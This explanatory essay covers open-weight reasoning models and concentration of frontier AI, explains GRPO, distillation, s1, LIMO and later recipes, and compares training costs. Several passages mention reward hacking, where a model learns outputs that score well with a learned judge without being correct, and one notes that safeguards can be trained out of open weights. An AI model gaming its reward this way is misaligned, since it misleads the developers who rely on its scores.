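# Open-weight reasoning models and the concentration of frontier AI in a few corporations and hedge funds

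## What is an open-weight reasoning model, and what is the worry about concentration?

An open-weight reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and whose weights anyone can download. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. Until January 2025, outsiders could use the strongest reasoning models only as a service, on terms set by the companies that built them. Since then, several developers, many of them Chinese, have published reasoning models that come close to the best closed ones. The worry about concentration is that a handful of companies, and perhaps a few financial firms, will end up controlling the most capable AI systems. These releases raise the question of whether open publication can prevent that.

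### How a reasoning model works

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

Most of that work happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers a family of six models. The largest processed 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing during pretraining, and this stage used most of the computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,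 2026), pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and fluent language but only continues text. Given an exam question, it may answer it or write a second one. Later stages make the model useful. In one of them, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. When a program can do the checking, as with a sum or a piece of code, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the largest K2-Horizon model, reinforcement learning and a final round of training on worked demonstrations took 13.3 days in total.

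Reasoning training teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. For example, a school buys 17 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 9 pencils to each of 22 pupils. How many are left? A model that answers at once has to produce the number in its next tokens, and it might write "16", which is plausible but wrong. A reasoning model first writes something like "17 boxes of 12 is 170 plus 34, so 204; 22 pupils at 9 each is 198; 204 minus 198 is 6", and then answers 6. These written steps are called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace.

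The trace helps because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and every token it writes becomes input for the next one. Once the model has written 204 and 198, only a subtraction remains. Today's strong models can do this sum without a trace, but a trace helps them in the same way with problems they cannot solve directly. Traces do not always help, and Bengio and colleagues note that some are irrelevant or repeat themselves without making progress.

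Longer traces require more inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers rather than during training. Reasoning models use it to answer more accurately. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports results on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The weights were the same in all three o1 results. What a reasoning model can do therefore depends partly on how much compute its user can afford, and someone who downloads the weights still has to pay for that compute.

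The trace is also separate from the answer, so whoever runs the model can show it or hide it. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card for a Chinese open-weight model, gives an example in which a user asks for three random numbers, and the model lists five in its trace but reports only the first three. If the user then asks for the other two, the model can find them only if the software feeds the old trace back in. OpenAI hid o1's raw traces and showed users a summary instead. Its stated reasons included user experience, the chance to monitor unaltered traces for signs of manipulation, and competitive advantage. A rival could use the traces for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer hide its traces.

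### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

"Open" covers very different degrees of access, and it is easiest to tell them apart by what an outsider can do with the model.

| | Run it | Modify it | Inspect it | Rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Only through the developer's service or a licensed host | Only as far as the provider offers fine-tuning (further training on the customer's examples) | Only the outputs that the provider shows | No |
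| Open-weight | Yes, on owned or rented machines | Yes, including the removal of safeguards | The weights and the full reasoning trace, but not necessarily the training data | Not from the weights alone |
| Fully open | Yes, on owned or rented machines | Yes, including the removal of safeguards | Also the training data and training code | Yes, given enough computing power |

Beyond even the closed row lie models that no outsider can reach at all, because the developer uses them only in-house.

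K2-Horizon is a fully open release. The team published the final weights of its six models, 380 checkpoints (snapshots of the weights during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. Few developers release nearly this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Someone who downloads such a model can study its behaviour in detail but has no way to find out what its developer trained it on.

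Kimi K3 is free to download, but a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot therefore says "open weight" and avoids "open source". The analyst firm RedMonk, in *open ai models* (2026), uses "fully open" more loosely, for any model under an approved open-source licence, whether or not the training data are public. The stricter sense, which requires weights, training data and training code together, is more useful for judging who can build a frontier model, because no one can learn how to make the next model from a permissive licence alone.

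### From o1 to Kimi K3

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and credited reinforcement learning for the gains, but did not publish the method. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that performed comparably to o1 on a number of benchmarks. The release surprised investors, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) records that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock-market history. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service in mid-July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Before then, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned, developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves. *The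 Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that both R1 and K3 were close to the frontier when they came out. On GDPval-AA v2, one of the tests in Moonshot's own comparison, K3 scored 1686, below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1747 but above its Claude Opus 4.8 at 1593.

### The worry, as three claims

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, released or not. Capability concentration means that few organisations can build, use or withhold such models. The worry about it combines three claims: that few organisations can build frontier models, that those organisations may keep the best ones for themselves, and that open research can prevent this. Some of these claims may be true even if others are false.

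Cost is the main evidence that few organizations can build frontier models. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the all-in cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, and adds that the universities behind many of the founding breakthroughs can hardly get access to state-of-the-art systems any more. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch lower, at hundreds of millions of dollars, but they drew on evidence from before December 2025, and an "all-in" figure may well include more than theirs does. Either amount is more than nearly every university and most companies can afford. High cost does not prove that newcomers are shut out, however. Moonshot got close to the frontier from outside the big American companies, and a university built K2-Horizon, though its report compares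 the largest model mainly with other open-weight models and notes a gap in expert-level science. A better test is how many developers reach the frontier and how long the rest take to match them. For open-weight models, that delay is called the capability lag, which Bengio and colleagues put at less than a year and Mozilla, in September 2026, at about four months.

Leading developers can keep their best models to themselves to different degrees. They already routinely sell access to a model while withholding its weights. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight big releases from that month, none of them with downloadable weights, including one from Alibaba, a company better known for open weights. Developers can also limit who gets access. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as its general flagship but has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and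 biology, mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. A developer can also run a model internally and disclose little about it, a practice that Bengio and colleagues single out as poorly understood from outside.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* observes that the valuations OpenAI and Anthropic hope for when they go public depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. That gives them a strong reason to guard the weights, but also a reason to sell access, because they depend on customers for revenue and earn none from a model customers cannot use. The claim would be much stronger with evidence of a wide and lasting gap between the models these companies run in-house and those they sell access to.

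A trading firm has no such reason to sell. If a model helps a hedge fund predict prices, the fund can profit by trading on the predictions, and it does best if no competitor has anything similar. It needs no customers or product launch, so the public might never learn that the model exists. Hedge funds also come into the argument because one of them, the Chinese fund High-Flyer, financed DeepSeek. Money from a trading business thus paid for one of the most influential open releases so far. The example is awkward for both sides, because DeepSeek published its weights but could as easily have kept them private.

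The claim that open research can prevent concentration is the least settled. It requires knowledge to flow from rich laboratories to poor ones, and somebody to keep publishing strong models. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI is sceptical that laboratories with little computing power will out-invent those with a lot; modern language models, scaling laws (the regularities that link a model's performance to its size, data and computing power) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. It sees more of an opening in replication, since a follower who copies a finished idea avoids most of the research costs of finding it. Distillation is one cheap way to follow, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly push the frontier forward. Followers can use these methods to keep the gap small, but they would need something else to take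 the lead.

Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* doubts that many businesses have a financial reason to keep publishing open models, since taking part properly costs billions of dollars, and it attributes most of the current effort to hope, principle or generosity. That seems slightly too gloomy. Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models because it expects customisable AI to sell more chips, and Amazon has now released an open-weight model too, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). An analyst quoted in the same article thinks open models may bring work to such companies' cloud services and hardware, while the revenue remains uncertain. If that is what sustains open weights, they are an odd remedy for concentration, because the supply depends on a few very large companies continuing to find it worthwhile.

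### The opposing worry

Others fear that openness will spread capable models too widely. Nobody can recall weights once they are public. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep and share it. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer who finds a dangerous flaw can fix a closed model for every user at once, but people who downloaded an open model may never install the fix. They add that users can train the safeguards away, and that the developer cannot watch for misuse on machines it does not control.

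Some people who depend on open models accept part of this. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi, an academic who calls open models a lifeline for research such as his own, grants that the security and safety concerns are "not invalid". He concedes that the refusals built into closed models are imperfect, but argues that a pistol locked in a cabinet is still safer than one lying on the table. He adds that regulation may be easier with a stable group of large companies, and that victims of an attack gain from having a liable party to turn to. The two worries therefore conflict, because the small number of developers that alarms people who fear concentration also gives regulators fewer firms to inspect.

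One way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If an equally capable model is already available for download, another may add little. Bengio and colleagues warn that this measure can mislead when applied to one release at a time, because each model may add only a small, acceptable risk to the one before while the total grows large.

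## How was frontier-style reasoning reproduced in the open?

Because OpenAI had not published o1's method, anyone who wanted to match the model had to find their own. By February 2025, two methods had been publicly shown to work. DeepSeek had a large base model attempt problems with known answers millions of times and reinforced the correct attempts. Other teams used distillation, training their models on reasoning traces from a stronger model, which is much easier.

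### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. R1, the model that startled investors, went through several more training stages that made it easier to use.

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to compute each token. The researchers trained it on questions that a program can mark: mathematics problems with a number or an expression as the answer, programming tasks with test cases, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. They left out mathematical proofs because these are hard to check automatically. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between a pair of tags and then give its answer, but they didn't show it any examples of good reasoning during this training.

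A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. Responses that used the tags properly earned a further reward of equal weight. The content of the reasoning was not rewarded. The researchers decided against using a second neural network as a judge because, over a long training run, a model tends to find outputs that score well with such a judge without being right, a problem known as reward hacking.

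The algorithm that turned these rewards into changes in the weights was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had developed earlier. For each question it works like this:

1. The current model writes a group of answers. DeepSeek used 16.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward, *r*.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. The result is the answer's advantage: *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
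4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely. A larger advantage produces a stronger adjustment.

Suppose a model writes 8 answers to a question and 2 are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for each correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or 0.433. Each correct answer therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only 1 of the 8 had been correct, it would have received +2.65. If 7 had been correct, each would have received only +0.38. GRPO thus reinforces a correct answer much more strongly when correct answers are rare.

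When all 8 answers are correct, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software usually adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the group about solving the problem, although R1-Zero could still learn to use the tags correctly if only some answers had them.

Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, so the choice of questions is important, and the choice of base model even more so. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 answers has about a 15% chance of containing at least one success. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance falls to 1.6%, and nearly all the computing spent on that problem is wasted.

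The full objective also limits how fast the model changes. For each answer, GRPO maximises

min( *ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A* ) − *βD*

Here *ρ* is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function holds *ρ* within a band around 1, so once a good answer has become likely enough, raising its probability further brings no gain. *D* is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of a reference copy, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for that divergence. DeepSeek set *β* at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without tying it to its starting point.

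GRPO is attractive mainly because it is simpler than the older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict from a half-finished answer what reward it will get. That takes a lot of memory and computing, and the prediction is especially hard for long reasoning traces, where a later passage may overturn an earlier one. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline instead, so it doesn't need the second network. DeepSeek's researchers compared the two on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at its usual default setting but nearly caught up after they tuned it. GRPO therefore seems to help small teams mostly by saving computing and effort.

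### What R1-Zero achieved

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, and training ran for 10,400 steps, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers in all. On AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics exam that OpenAI had used to evaluate o1, its average score with a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from fewer than 5 of the 30 problems to more than 23. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature* in September 2025, gives the same figures.

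The model's responses grew steadily longer during training, although no reward depended on length. The model began to check earlier steps and try different approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common, and in one trace the model stopped in the middle of an equation to go over it again, a passage the researchers call an "aha moment". A plausible reason is that answers containing a check were right more often, so GRPO made checking more common.

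The 2024 exam was public before training ended, so a model might have seen its solutions. The researchers also tested the finished R1 on the 2025 exam, which took place after its training. R1 solved 75% of the problems, slightly below its 79.8% on the 2024 exam, while o1 solved 80%. Memorisation alone could not have produced R1's 2025 score.

Drawing more answers from an ordinary model does not have the same effect. In DeepSeek's tests, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 problems with one attempt and 13.4% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. A model writing one long trace can go back and correct its mistakes, which it cannot do across separate attempts.

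### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its reasoning traces were difficult to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. To fix these weaknesses, the researchers went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it in four stages.

DeepSeek's researchers began by fine-tuning the base model on a set of example reasoning traces, a step they call a cold start. To make the examples, R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of thousands of problems, and the researchers kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more of them the same way, and people checked the results. The researchers preferred first-person traces because users find them more engaging, but they warn that this lifelike style reflects DeepSeek's engineering and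 is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

The researchers then ran a round of GRPO with the same program-checked rewards as R1-Zero, plus a reward for keeping the trace in a single language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. In the third stage, the improved model answered a large set of questions several times each, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. This technique, called rejection sampling, yielded about 600,000 reasoning examples. The researchers added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and fine-tuned on the combined set.

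The fourth stage was another round of reinforcement learning, with program-checked rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Those reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking, so the researchers used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, adds that learned rewards are feasible only after the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid.

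The researchers measured the model after every stage:

| | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | IFEval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After the cold start | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
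| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The cold start lowered the model's mathematics score by almost 19 points, which the next two stages recovered. The last stage did little for reasoning but greatly improved how much people would like the answers. R1 still scored below R1-Zero on graduate-level science questions and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it got 78.8 against R1-Zero's 88.1. R1 therefore differs from R1-Zero mostly in usability, and a team that only wants to reproduce the reasoning can skip much of the extra training.

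DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed. One was to reward each step of the reasoning separately. The researchers found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and using a model trained to judge the steps again led to reward hacking. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to explore many possible continuations and follow the promising ones. Text allows vastly more continuations than a board game, and the researchers could not train a good enough network to guide the search. They add that neither failure proves the approach hopeless. Still, it was useful for anyone trying to copy o1 to learn that a simple check on the final answer had been enough.

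### Distillation

To distil a reasoning model, a developer has it write traces and answers for many questions, discards the bad ones, and trains a smaller model to predict each token of the rest. This is the same procedure as pretraining, but with text from the larger "teacher" model instead of the web. It gives the smaller "student" model far more information than reinforcement learning does, because every token is a training target, while GRPO assigns a single score to an answer thousands of tokens long. The examples in DeepSeek's distillation set averaged 5,355 tokens.

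DeepSeek used its 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. It also tested the alternative. The researchers took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model and trained it directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science questions. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, next to two closed models without reasoning training:

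| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
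| Qwen 32B, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The smallest model, which can run on an ordinary laptop, beat both closed models at competition mathematics, a result DeepSeek rightly calls remarkable. But it did much worse than either at science and programming. Distillation seems to transfer a way of working through problems more readily than knowledge, and a small model can store less knowledge.

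At 32 billion parameters, distillation beat direct reinforcement learning on every test, by more than 25 points in mathematics. DeepSeek's researchers conclude that small models do better when they learn from a stronger model, and that reinforcement learning on small models takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. The comparison leaves out the computing used to create the stronger model, which a team without access to one would also need. DeepSeek did not try distillation followed by reinforcement learning, which it expects would help substantially.

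### s1 and its thousand examples

DeepSeek used a large example set. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked in *s1* how small such a set could be. Their team, mostly at Stanford University and the University of Washington, gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, including mathematics competitions, science olympiads and Stanford's own doctoral exams in statistics. For each question they obtained a reasoning trace and an answer from Gemini Flash Thinking, a closed Google model whose traces were visible at the time. They then cut the collection to 1,000 questions in three steps.

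Removing failed requests and badly formatted examples left 51,581 questions. The team then had two Qwen models attempt them and dropped every question that either could solve, which left 24,496. For variety, they sorted these by subject, then repeatedly picked a subject at random and a question within it, favoring those with long traces, until they had a set covering 50 fields. The final thousand also included 384 questions they had set aside from sources they trusted.

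When the team chose 1,000 examples at random, for length alone, or for variety alone, scores on AIME 2024 were around 30% lower on average than with its careful selection. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the carefully selected 1,000.

The team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that could already follow instructions. Training took 26 minutes and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. They then added budget forcing, which controls the length of the model's reasoning as it answers, without changing its weights. A reasoning model ends its trace with a special marker before it gives the answer. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts that marker early. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait". In the team's example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry" and is about to stop at 2. After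 the forced "Wait", it rereads the word and counts 3.

With budget forcing, the score rose from 50.0% to 56.7%. On a 30-problem exam, that is an increase from 15 correct answers to 17, which is weak evidence that the method works. Scores on the other tests also rose slightly, from 56.6% to 59.6% in science and from 92.6% to 93.0% on a broader mathematics set. The gains level off after about six forced continuations, and blocking the marker too often can send the model into a loop. The fine-tuning is the more important result, since it took the model from 8 correct answers to 15.

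Muennighoff and colleagues point out that s1 beat o1-preview, the early version of o1, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. That is a relative figure, based on scores of 56.7% and 44.6%. The full o1 did much better than either, and o1-preview scored well above s1 in science. Comparing distilled models with their teachers is more informative, and on AIME 2024 all four of the models considered here scored below their teachers. The s1 model scored 56.7% and its Gemini teacher 60.0%, while DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% and its teacher, R1, 79.8%. The other two models came from open projects that each used 17,000 examples. Bespoke-32B learned from R1 and scored 63.3%, while Sky-T1 scored 43.3% after learning from Alibaba's QwQ, which scored 50.0%. With equal numbers of examples, the model with the better teacher scored much higher, though the two projects may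 have differed in other ways.

Ye and colleagues, in *LIMO* (2025), got a similar result with even less data. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 carefully chosen examples and at first reported about 57% on AIME 2024. They argue that pretraining had already given the model the mathematics it needed, so a few good demonstrations were enough to show it how to use that knowledge.

### How much was already in the base model?

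If LIMO's explanation is right, these projects reproduced less than they seemed to, because they would have brought out an ability that came from someone else's pretraining. *Neural Thickets* (2026) sets out the general view that post-training selects or sharpens skills and adds few new ones. On this view, reasoning training teaches a base model to reliably solve problems that it could previously solve only once in many attempts.

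DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero fits this quite well. The pretraining text for DeepSeek-V3-Base contained a lot of mathematics and code, which DeepSeek says let the model produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. DeepSeek also acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include such text on purpose. R1-Zero may therefore have started with some reasoning learned indirectly from a competitor.

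To rule that out, the researchers ran a second experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data could not have contained traces from a reasoning model like o1. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, against 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce reasoning without such traces to copy, though at this size the result is far below R1.

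Qwen2-Math improved in this experiment with only 7 billion parameters, which is slightly at odds with another of DeepSeek's findings. Early in the project, the researchers tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As the responses grew longer, they became repetitive. The researchers saw large gains only in models with 32 billion parameters or more, and concluded that size was decisive. The most likely reason Qwen2-Math improved is its specialised mathematical pretraining, which would mean that a base model's training data matters as well as its size.

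In January 2025, TinyZero, a project by Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed the same thing on a small scale. They applied reinforcement learning to small Qwen base models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to try a combination, check the total and try another, while one with half a billion only guessed. Small models can sometimes solve Countdown by luck, so their groups of answers contain the mixture of right and wrong that this kind of training needs. TinyZero reproduced the mechanism of R1-Zero, but its models came nowhere near R1-Zero's ability.

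I find the selection view convincing for s1 and LIMO, because a thousand examples can hardly have taught a model much mathematics. I am less sure it is right for R1-Zero, which needed millions of attempts.

s1, LIMO and TinyZero all began with weights that Alibaba had chosen to publish, and a small team could not have repeated any of them without a strong base model.

### The recipe in 2026

Two technical reports from 2026 show how much the method has changed since R1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek now trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, programming, agent tasks (in which a model acts through software tools) and following instructions, instead of putting one model through a single sequence of stages. It fine-tunes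 each specialist on examples from its field, trains it further with GRPO, and then trains one model to combine all the specialists.

It does so by on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation the student studies text that the teacher wrote. Here the student writes the text itself, and the specialists supply the probabilities they would have given to each next token. Training reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over possible tokens of

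*p*(student) × log( *p*(student) / *p*(teacher) )

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token adds 1.15 to the sum. If the probabilities are swapped, it subtracts about 0.12. The method therefore penalizes the student heavily for writing what the teacher would not, and much less for leaving out one of the teacher's options. It also corrects the student's own mistakes, which may never appear in a teacher's traces.

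DeepSeek also redesigned the model so that long traces need less computation and memory. In the standard design, the computation needed to relate each token to all earlier ones grows with the square of the text's length. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and a tenth of the working memory for earlier tokens. DeepSeek estimates that the model's reasoning still trails the best closed models by three to six months.

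*K2-Horizon*, from a university team, also trains specialists, but combines them by merging their weights directly. Its largest model combines five, trained for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when unsure. Each specialist worked in an environment such as a search engine, a sandboxed computer or a simulated user, and a checker scored the outcome. R1, by contrast, could not use tools, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. The merge took a few minutes and kept most of what each specialist had gained. A final round of fine-tuning on demonstrations addressed the remaining weaknesses.

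That last round took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 for the reinforcement learning, and used 330 billion tokens, compared with about 4.3 billion for R1's 800,000 examples. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) also lists a large set, 4.6 million reasoning examples, for a model trained on English and Korean examples, with a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off. These larger datasets are consistent with s1, since a thousand examples may be enough to bring out a model's ability in competition mathematics but far too few for a model that has to search, write code and handle office files.

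Examples of reasoning also now enter training much earlier. The K2 team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, including worked mathematics, reasoning about code and examples of planning. It added records of agents at work in the next stage, well before any reinforcement learning. Because such a base model has already been trained on a vast amount of step-by-step reasoning, an experiment like R1-Zero, which tested what reinforcement learning could do without demonstrations, would now be hard to interpret.

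Small models remain difficult to train with reinforcement learning. When the K2 team applied it in mathematics to a late version of its smallest model (0.9 billion parameters), the outputs lost their variety. Methods like GRPO compare a model's answers to the same problem, so they have little to compare when the answers are nearly identical. The team solved this by alternating between mathematics and programming, then finished training by distilling from several teacher models at once.

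## What did the reproductions cost, and what did they leave out?

Published costs for reasoning models range from a few dollars to several million, mainly because the low figures cover only the last step of training. Developers usually calculate the cost by multiplying GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price, often $2 an hour. GPU-hours on different chips are only roughly comparable, since an H100 does far more work in an hour than the older A100.

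DeepSeek published this calculation for its base model in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and for the reasoning training in *DeepSeek-R1*. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually detailed account of what a fully open reasoning model costs. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) repeats the developers' own cost estimate for DeepScaleR, a small model distilled from R1 and then trained further with reinforcement learning. The prices for TinyZero and Sky-T1 also come from their developers.

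| Model | Starting point | GPU-hours | Cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5 32B and Gemini's traces | 7 (H100) | $14 at $2 an hour | The final fine-tuning run |
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5 3B | not given | under $30 | Reinforcement learning on one number puzzle |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5 32B and QwQ's traces | 152 (H100) | under $450 | The final fine-tuning run |
| DeepScaleR | R1's 1.5B distilled model | 3,800 (A100) | about $4,500 | Reinforcement learning |
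| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 147,000 (H800) | $294,000 | Training R1-Zero, making the examples, training R1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | None | 1.38 million (H100) | $2.75 million | Pretraining to final evaluation, including crashes and repeated runs |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 2.79 million (H800) | $5.58 million | The final training run, mostly pretraining |

DeepSeek's figures are easy to check. R1-Zero ran on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 took another 41,000, and the example sets took 5,000. For the base model, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives an outside estimate of 2.5 million GPU-hours, based on the model's size and training data, which is close to the reported 2.8 million. But it used a lower hourly price, so its cost estimate was only $2.9 million. The reported amount of computing is therefore credible, but the dollar figure depends heavily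 on the assumed hourly price.

### Why s1 cost both $6 and $50

Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on 16 H100 chips for 26 minutes. That is 6.9 GPU-hours, or about $14 at $2 an hour. Tim Kellogg guessed "~$6?" in a Bluesky thread about the paper, and Willison then repeated the $6 in a blog post as the cost of the run. That figure implies 87 cents per GPU-hour, which is very low for an H100. Press reports settled on "under $50", which would allow up to $7.20 per GPU-hour. Both figures cover the same seven GPU-hours and differ only in the hourly price they imply.

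### What the figures leave out

The seven GPU-hours leave out the team's comparison run on all 59,000 examples, which took 394 GPU-hours, or 56 times as much computing. They also leave out generating the Gemini traces and filtering the questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the grader. Someone repeating s1 today can download the finished examples and skip all of this.

The largest cost left out is pretraining the base model, Qwen, which Alibaba had already paid for. Olmo 3 has the same number of parameters as s1, and its first 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024. That is about 977,000 GPU-hours, or 140,000 times the computing used to fine-tune s1. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost nearly $2 million.

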